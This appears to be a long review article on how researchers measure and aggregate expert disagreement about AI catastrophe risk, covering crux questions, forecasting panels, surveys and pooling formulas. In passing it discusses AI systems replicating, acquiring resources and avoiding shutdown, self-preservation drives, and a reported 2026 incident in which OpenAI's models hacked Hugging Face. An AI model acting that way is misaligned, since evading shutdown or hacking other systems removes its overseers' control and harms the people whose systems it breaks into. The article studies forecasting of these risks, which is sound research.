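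Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. A more surprising one was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate instrumental convergence. Several sceptics had complained about the lack of real examples, yet such papers wouldn't have changed what most of them thought.

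The wording may be the reason. One participant thought a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult to produce, and another had already reviewed a paper claiming to provide one. A harder test might have been a good crux. CruxBench contains an example of how much such details matter. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One AI model proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another proposed asking whether they would arrest *and* charge one. The arrests moved the betting odds sharply, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second scored 0.002 bits because the odds had already adjusted when the charges came four days later.

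For the concerned group, the most informative question was about 15% economic growth by 2070, with a median share of 8.93%. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some argued that an economy can only grow that fast if people have learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw the growth as evidence that dangerous AI was on its way. People may therefore agree about whether AI will transform the economy and still draw opposite conclusions about the risk.

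### Red flags and green flags

An alarming event that almost nobody expects has a low VOI, so Rosenberg and colleagues also list red flags, which would make a group much more worried if they happened, and green flags, which would make it less worried. The table gives each group's median forecasts. For comparison, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

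| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two major disasters, the second much worse | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Sceptics | 5% | 0.05% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% |
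| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | Concerned | 5% | 2% |
| Someone builds a capable language model that provably never describes violence | Concerned | 10% | 8% |

To be consistent, the sceptics had to consider their red flags unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Red flags are probably more useful than VOI to a government deciding what should trigger an emergency review, because once an event has happened, it no longer matters how unlikely it seemed in 2023.

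The answers about rare events were unreliable. The concerned group answered the question about escalating disasters twice. In the ten-minute version, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%, which made the disasters one of the group's biggest red flags. In the hour-long version it was 17%, which made the same disasters a green flag. One participant answered 90% and another 6%, presumably because some saw the disasters as proof that AI was out of control, while others thought they would frighten governments into acting in time. The median is a poor basis for policy because it changed direction between the two versions.

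### When an answer brings two people closer

VOD applies the same mathematics to pairs of people. The researchers measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b by adding the KL divergence in both directions, which simplifies to:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

They then compare the disagreement now with its average after the crux is settled:

VOD = D now − [q × D if the event happens + (1 − q) × D if it doesn't]

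The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so q is a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux and the two should end up closer together. If VOD is negative, the question is a divergent crux and they should end up further apart.

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective plans for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents (11 people on each side). The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

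The researchers illustrate the result with the median pair, Yael and a sceptic called Blake.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22.2%. On the logarithmic measure, the disagreement should shrink by 5.35%, which the researchers express as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the fall is small, and it comes almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. Blake's estimate hardly changes, and the gap widens if the evaluators do find the abilities.

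The expected gap also depends on whose probability for the finding is used. The average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right, but 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. Yael doesn't expect to move towards Blake on average. VOD shows convergence only because it uses a lower probability for the finding than Yael does.

This is true of every convergent crux. Suppose two people agree that an event has probability q. Call their forecasts a₁ and b₁ if it happens, and a₀ and b₀ if it doesn't. By the consistency rule,

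q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

If both people give the crux the same probability, the difference between their forecasts, averaged over the crux's two outcomes, has to equal today's difference. The average *size* of the gap therefore can't be smaller than it is now. The formula in Appendix 2 has the same limit because D is convex, which means that its average over the two outcomes is never less than its value for the average forecasts. With equal probabilities, VOD is therefore zero or negative, so the two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about the crux itself.

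Suppose the two people in the VOI examples had the same event in mind and each gave it a 20% chance. They are 24 points apart now. That gap would fall to 2.8 points if the event happened and rise to 29.3 if it didn't, so on average it would stay at 24. On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement would grow by about 30%. The question would be among the most informative either could ask, but it would still be a divergent crux.

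People who disagree widely about the crux, by contrast, have a lot of room to converge. Riley, who was concerned, gave the evaluators a 55% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, while Flint, a sceptic, gave them 1%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement.

The strongest divergent crux was whether the alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would lower a risk estimate of 30% to 15% if it happened, or raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would keep an estimate of 0.0000001% either way. The most likely result is that the researchers stay worried, Riley becomes more worried and Claire doesn't react. The concerned participants tended to expect both more bad signs and more good news than the sceptics did. They should move towards the sceptics if the bad signs haven't appeared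 by 2030, and away from them if the good news hasn't.

The researchers also calculated how much each group should expect the *other* to learn, by combining one group's changes of forecast with the other's probabilities for the events. If the concerned are right about how often evaluators will find dangerous abilities, the sceptics should expect to learn much more from that question than they currently do. Their median VOI for it rises about 120-fold, which moves the question from eighth place to second.

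The blog post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a more basic objection to the whole approach, which it describes as asking people many conditional questions about the same final outcome and comparing which ones matter to whom. It argues that people who disagree often see the world differently. If a sceptic's view depends on how long companies take to adopt new technology, a list of questions about AI's abilities may miss that. The post suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities, which would at least show where the two views differ.

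### Conditional Trees

In another project, the institute asked experts to build such breakdowns themselves. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would shift that estimate substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree. An interviewee could therefore name something that mattered only if AI had already caused a serious accident.

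The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts on them. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms. The table shows the three best from each source.

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
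| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A well-known bet on when a machine will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Emulation of a human brain | Platforms | 0.23% |

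Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were 11 times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

The platforms' questions are easy to beat because users choose them for their own interest, and nobody had picked these 10 for what they might reveal about extinction. With eight raters, one person's large update can also raise an average substantially. The shares look higher than the 2023 collaboration's partly because these are means and the collaboration's are medians.

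About 20% of the questions from the interviews concerned harm done by AI, compared with 7% on the platforms, and another 20% concerned alignment, compared with 12%. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts cared more about alignment. This resembles the split in the 2023 project, though McCaslin and colleagues call their evidence weak. They also say the method takes a lot of work, and suggest shortening the interviews or using AI models to draft the questions.

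The institute later opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). For each indicator, forecasters also estimate the chance of extinction if it occurs and if it doesn't. The 2023 participants did not give the "if it doesn't" probability themselves.

### Predicted changes of mind and real ones

All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and the 2023 project gives some reason to doubt that they do. The concerned participants mostly expected questions about particular AI policies to change their forecasts little. Yet three of them cited policy news as their reason for lowering their forecasts during the project. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent. Participants may have cared about the general political mood and not about any specific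 policy, but then the questions missed what would change their minds.

Participants may also have underrated questions because they pictured different events. The data file in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the project, includes a sceptic whose 3% forecast wouldn't change if AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people. The question therefore scores as having no value for this participant, though a real attack on a hospital might still change their forecast.

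CruxBench measures real changes of belief. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, and gave eight AI models up to ten news articles about each. For each question, each model proposed one crux that should be resolved within a 30-day window. The researchers compared the Polymarket question's average betting price in the 24 hours before the crux was resolved with its average in the 24 hours after.

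The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, and the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so newer models would probably do better. Other AI models' average squared forecasting error also fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when they learned the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's crux questions.

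Prices can move for reasons unrelated to the crux, and a market on next month's news is much easier to study than beliefs about 2100. But the same approach could work for AI risk if forecasters recorded their estimates regularly and researchers checked what happened after each important event.

The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have been a good occasion to measure this, because it bears on at least two of the 2023 cruxes. One is whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes autonomous hacking. The incident appears to meet that condition, so the answer depends on what OpenAI did with the models afterwards.

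The incident also comes closer to resolving the evaluator question, but it doesn't resolve it. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and breaking into another company's systems is different from doing these things. "Avoid shutdown" is also vague. It could mean keeping spare copies on several cloud services, or breaking into secure computing centres and continuing to run there, which is much harder.

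Alex Lawsen pointed out that when a question mentions an AI resisting shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous will picture an alarming event, while a sceptic will picture one that only technically meets the criteria. The two might give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to the same real event.

McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. The evaluator question would be a good test. If evaluators report all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate should rise about tenfold, to 1%. A sceptic who stayed at 0.1% would need to explain what they had learned since 2023 that made the finding less alarming.

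## Collecting reasons without an exchange between experts

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the 2023 collaboration, so it would be hard to repeat with hundreds of people. Less time-consuming methods collect experts' reasons without asking the experts to reply to one another. Most use questionnaires, but one uses language models to collect reasons from experts' existing public statements, which takes none of the experts' time.

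### A survey of 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts on which common arguments about AI risk they accepted. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

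The arguments came from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. Field used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, then reworded the top nine as statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. They also rated how well they knew eight technical terms, read a short passage about AI, and rated the nine statements again. They could add their own reasons only in some optional text boxes. For each of seven statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed before reading the passage.

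| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
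| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field describes the first result, which the abstract rounds to 78%, as a broad consensus. But 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. These views are consistent, but they show that agreeing with the first statement is weak evidence of how worried someone is.

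Field also finds two clusters of belief. The "controllable tool" cluster holds that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster holds that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The evidence is a chart that links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). Field doesn't count how many experts belong to each cluster, and the same chart could come from a sample in which most experts fell between the two. It's safer to read the clusters as beliefs that tend to go together than as two groups of people.

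The comparison between professions is even less reliable. Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, not 111, probably because many respondents dropped out before that question. The average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, not only 21% as the abstract states. Some of the others probably accept the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

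Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The difference is large, but only about 25 people knew the term well. Some of them were presumably safety researchers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

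The 2023 collaboration is a better test of this explanation, and its result counts against it, since the sceptics could restate most of the concerned side's main arguments and remained sceptical. Field's reading exercise didn't support the explanation either. The software randomly gave each person one of four texts: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or, as a control, a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change wasn't statistically significant. By that stage 87 people remained, about 22 per text, so the exercise could have detected only a large effect.

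Field's percentages may also be out of date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### One evening at Harvard

People who are newer to the subject seem to change their views more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

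About 180 people came, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after. In each survey, they chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average, calculated from the band midpoints, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

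| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the idea that people who already know an argument have taken it into account. It also fits Field's result, since nearly all of its respondents worked in AI. But the 20% of experts who became less worried were two people, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

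There are good reasons to be cautious about the overall rise. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted beyond the evening. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin raised counterarguments as moderator, but no sceptic was there to press them. People with little prior knowledge became an average of 0.8 points more confident in their estimates, on a five-point scale, after hearing one advocate for about an hour. An equally good sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

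The survey didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. Kestin and Soares suggest that this point may have mattered more to experts, which might explain why two of them lowered their estimates. A single text box would have let those two give their reasons.

### A panel that answers every month

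In a more recent project, the Forecasting Research Institute does ask participants for their reasons. It launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

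Each survey has five or six forecasting questions with precise criteria for deciding the answer, and panellists write a rationale for each forecast. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. People and language models score the rationales by criteria that the institute keeps secret to prevent gaming. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

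The institute had learned from complaints about the XPT's sample. Twenty-eight per cent of LEAP's expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the experts it set out to represent. When Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight, the main results barely changed. This is a better check than most expert surveys of AI have had, though weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

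LEAP also separates two things that a simple spread of answers mixes up, namely how much experts disagree with one another and how unsure each of them is. On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a central estimate. The total variation then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within their forecasts is 10² = 100. Their central estimates each lie 10 points from the mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half the total. The actual split was similar. Across the questions that allowed this calculation, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from the experts' own uncertainty,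 so about half of the spread would remain even if every expert adopted the same central estimate.

The disagreements can be very large. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

In April and May 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first survey. Panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About 74% of participants stayed within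 one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise. That is needed here because almost as many people made a large move down as up, and RAND's control group had already shown that people change their answers when simply asked again.

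The same survey asked when AI could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had been too cautious and superforecasters more so.

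In LEAP's ninth survey, experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts, asked about the same death toll, had given medians of 0.35% and 5%. LEAP's lower figure for 2050 could reflect four more years of evidence, but LEAP also includes many economists and policy researchers and gives less weight to effective altruists.

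### Who checks the summary?

LEAP's panellists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three surveys, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The institute's staff analyse these to find the mechanisms that people who forecast fast and slow progress rely on. Panellists don't exchange reasons during a survey. Once the institute reports the results, they can compare their forecasts with other people's and read its analysis, but they don't have to respond to any of the arguments in it. Because LEAP repeats some questions months later, it somewhat resembles a very slow Delphi without the step of asking outliers to justify their forecasts.

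The prizes don't replace that step, because an accurate forecast can rest on a bad reason, and a judge who scores a rationale for quality doesn't look for its weakest point as an opponent would.

Panellists also don't review the institute's summary before it comes out. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers and that the institute's blog post had lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious stake here. Still, a Delphi panel would have seen a summary of its answers before the final round and could have objected then.

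A similar loss of detail affected one of LEAP's first results. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. But the question was which of three scenarios panellists would consider closest to reality in 2030, so someone could choose "rapid" without expecting any prize-worthy novels.

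### Language models as readers of a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) draws on existing interviews instead of a questionnaire. It uses language models to reconstruct the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews have featured many prominent AI researchers. The revised version of September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

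Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked on each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then extracted 1,943 conclusions from the summaries, along with the premises behind each. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They also added premises that a guest seemed to assume but hadn't stated.

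Next, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that contradicted each other. They then checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the two speakers settled another one. Those that wouldn't disappear counted as "roots".

The table shows the share of roots of each type. Figures in brackets are the shares expected if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. For values in the companionship debate, both figures are shares of all contradictions, not just roots.

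| Type of premise | Extinction and other existential risks | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk and jobs are mainly about what AI will do and how, rather than what is desirable. Values and definitions seem to matter more in disputes about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but thought real human contact was preferable. But the companionship debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and its excess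 of disagreements about values isn't statistically significant.

The low figure for values in the existential-risk debate depends partly on the kind of conclusion the models compared. If one guest says that catastrophe is likely and another says it isn't, they will naturally argue about causes and forecasts. Values come up much sooner in a debate over whether to delay a useful technology to reduce a small risk. The researchers cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support, but its main question was also about a probability, so it left little room for values.

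Two doctoral students checked part of the process by extracting arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then reviewing the models' output for the same texts. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments and found that the models had missed others. After improvements, both fully accepted 196 of 200, which is a good result, although the second test reused the same 30 summaries. The students didn't check the summaries against the interviews or review the later stage, which used the models to determine who disagreed with whom about what.

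One of the study's own examples goes wrong at that later stage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that the risks are manageable because superintelligence will emerge gradually, which gives developers time to add safeguards. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, arguing that it would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. The models found seven contradictions and traced four of them to a fifth, about the path of AI development. But for that fifth one, they matched LeCun's claim that progress will be gradual with Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and meet malicious people. Both claims could be true, and Yampolskiy could accept gradual progress and still think that control will eventually fail.

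The other two roots were whether good AIs could be used against rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies is a useful guide. The models treated these as independent, but in both, LeCun's claim contradicts the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that an existential risk allows no second chance. If the two men agreed on whether people could recover from a serious failure, both contradictions would probably disappear.

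### What a reply would add

Koçak and colleagues write that their method gives bystanders much of the map that the 2023 collaboration laboriously built. The method does quickly produce a fairly good list of arguments. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that clarifications and concessions in a real conversation could remove some disagreements and reveal others. The LeCun example suggests that this limitation is serious, because a single reply from Yampolskiy could have shown that the supposed main disagreement was not the main one.

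Field's text boxes contain another missed reply. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that people assume the warnings are only about language models. The second comment answers the first, but the first respondent never saw it. That respondent might have granted the point and said that their doubt was about timing, or might have insisted that no other kind of AI was worth worrying about yet. Of these two disagreements, only the one about timing would change much with faster progress.

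The reply can come from a researcher instead of an opponent. Researchers on the 2023 project called three sceptics to ask about their surprisingly late dates for AI displacing humans. A survey team could do the same with a handful of its most puzzling respondents. This would take far less work than eight weeks of moderated debate. The debate changed few forecasts, so a team that skipped it would mainly lose clarification rather than agreement.

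Language models can also help people who do reply to each other. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of psychologists over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted and organised each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments to test them. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People overestimated minorities in general, and more so when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

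Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this procedure with a collaboration that had no AI help, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. Unlike in the podcast study, the people whose claims the models had organised could correct mistakes, because they went on to design the experiments. No experiment can settle whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, but the first half of the procedure would still apply to that question. Koçak and colleagues could send LeCun and Yampolskiy the arguments that the models attributed to them, and ask each to mark what is wrong and answer the other's strongest point.

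## What averages and argument maps each tell a decision maker

Suppose a minister wants one figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and has only the final medians from the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned. The simple mean is about 10%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 0.12% becomes 0.0012 and 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

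√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

which converts back to a probability of 1.7%.

The first answer is about six times the second, though both come from the same two numbers. Neither matches the view of a typical member of either group. If the minister had promised to act on any risk above 5%, the choice of formula would determine whether the minister had to act.

Each formula can be defended. The simple mean is right for someone who gives each camp a 50% chance of having the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds works better with new evidence. Suppose both camps agree that some finding doubles the odds of catastrophe. With the geometric mean, the minister gets 3.4% whether the odds are doubled before or after pooling. With the simple mean, the minister gets 16.8% if each camp updates before pooling and 18.3% if the update comes after.

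The two averages also have opposite faults. The sceptics' estimates barely affect the simple mean. If their median fell tenfold, to 0.012%, the mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would drop to 0.5%. But very small numbers can dominate the geometric mean. One sceptic began the project at one in a billion (0.0000001%). Pooled with 20%, that gives 0.0016%. If the same person had said one in a million, the result would have been 0.05%, about thirty times higher, and it's hard to believe that anyone can tell those two probabilities apart.

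### The case for a single number

Numerical forecasts have the advantage that they can be proved wrong. The XPT's forecasts of AI progress had been public for two years when the results showed that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated its pace. A list of reasons why progress might be fast or slow would have been consistent with any result.

Anyone deciding how much to spend also needs a probability. Suppose a programme costing $50 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. If it rejects the programme on cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. It's better to debate that figure openly than to leave it implicit in a budget. But a probability isn't enough on its own. Saeri and colleagues point out that their Delphi can't support a cost-benefit analysis, because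 it ranked risks by how dangerous 272 experts perceived them to be and didn't assess which remedies would work.

Pooled judgements are usually more accurate than individual ones, as they were in the XPT, but they keep any bias that most of the group shares. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) add that apparent agreement may make people more confident in the biased judgement.

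Not all of this carries over to forecasts of extinction by 2100, which nobody will be able to score for decades. Averaging cancels errors when guesses scatter around the truth, but the 2023 forecasts came from two groups that researchers had picked because their views were far apart, so there is no particular reason to expect the midpoint between them to be accurate. The minister still needs a number for spending decisions, but could run the calculation twice, once with each group's forecast.

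Averaging also hides disagreement among experts, which can be a useful warning. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a theoretical paper on combining opinions, describes a decision maker who trusts two experts much more than two others. If the trusted pair put an event at 20% and 80% while the other two both say 50%, the average is 50%. It would still be 50% if the trusted pair both said 50% and the other two were split, but the decision maker has more reason to be nervous in the first case. The paper cites earlier findings that people feel unsure of the odds when they see experts disagree. A decision maker who receives only the average would miss this reason for doubt.

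### What a map adds, and four questions to ask of it

An argument map sets out the positions in a dispute, the reasons for each, and how those reasons support or contradict one another. It is useful to a government mainly because it helps officials tell apart kinds of disagreement that call for different action. They can commission research on a disputed fact, set a date to revisit a disputed forecast, and rewrite a question that people have read in two ways, but a dispute about values is for elected politicians to decide.

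An argument map can also stay useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose evaluators reported that an AI model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A minister who knew only the pooled figure would not know how to revise it, but the 2023 project's results would show that the median sceptic's estimate should rise about tenfold.

The table puts the same four questions to each exercise. The first is whether each side would recognise the account of its own view.

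| Exercise | Does each side recognise its view? | Disputes sorted by kind? | Evidence that would move someone? | Did anyone move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy Delphi on European rules | Nobody checked | Partly: separate ratings for desirability and probability | No | Nobody revised an answer |
| SHERPA's ethics Delphi | Panel saw a summary, but no check | Partly: desirability, feasibility and probability | No | Unknown: researchers couldn't link answers |
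| AGI real-time Delphi | Panel's own words were visible, but no check | No | No | Not reported |
| 272-expert Delphi | Panel could compare the summary with full comments | Partly: researchers separated facts from values afterwards | No | Some did; total not reported |
| XPT | Teams wrote their own summaries | No | A little, in a later survey | Few |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Mostly: 9 of 12 main arguments matched | Partly: near-term, long-term and worldview | Yes | 15 of 22, mostly by small amounts |
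| *Conditional Trees* | Each interviewee described their own view | By topic only | Yes | Not tested |
| Survey of 111 AI experts | Nobody checked | No | No | No significant change after reading |
| LEAP | Panellists don't review the summary first | Partly: disagreement separated from individual uncertainty | No | About a quarter, by more than one level on an eight-month-old question |
| Podcast study | Nobody asked the guests | Yes | No | Not applicable |

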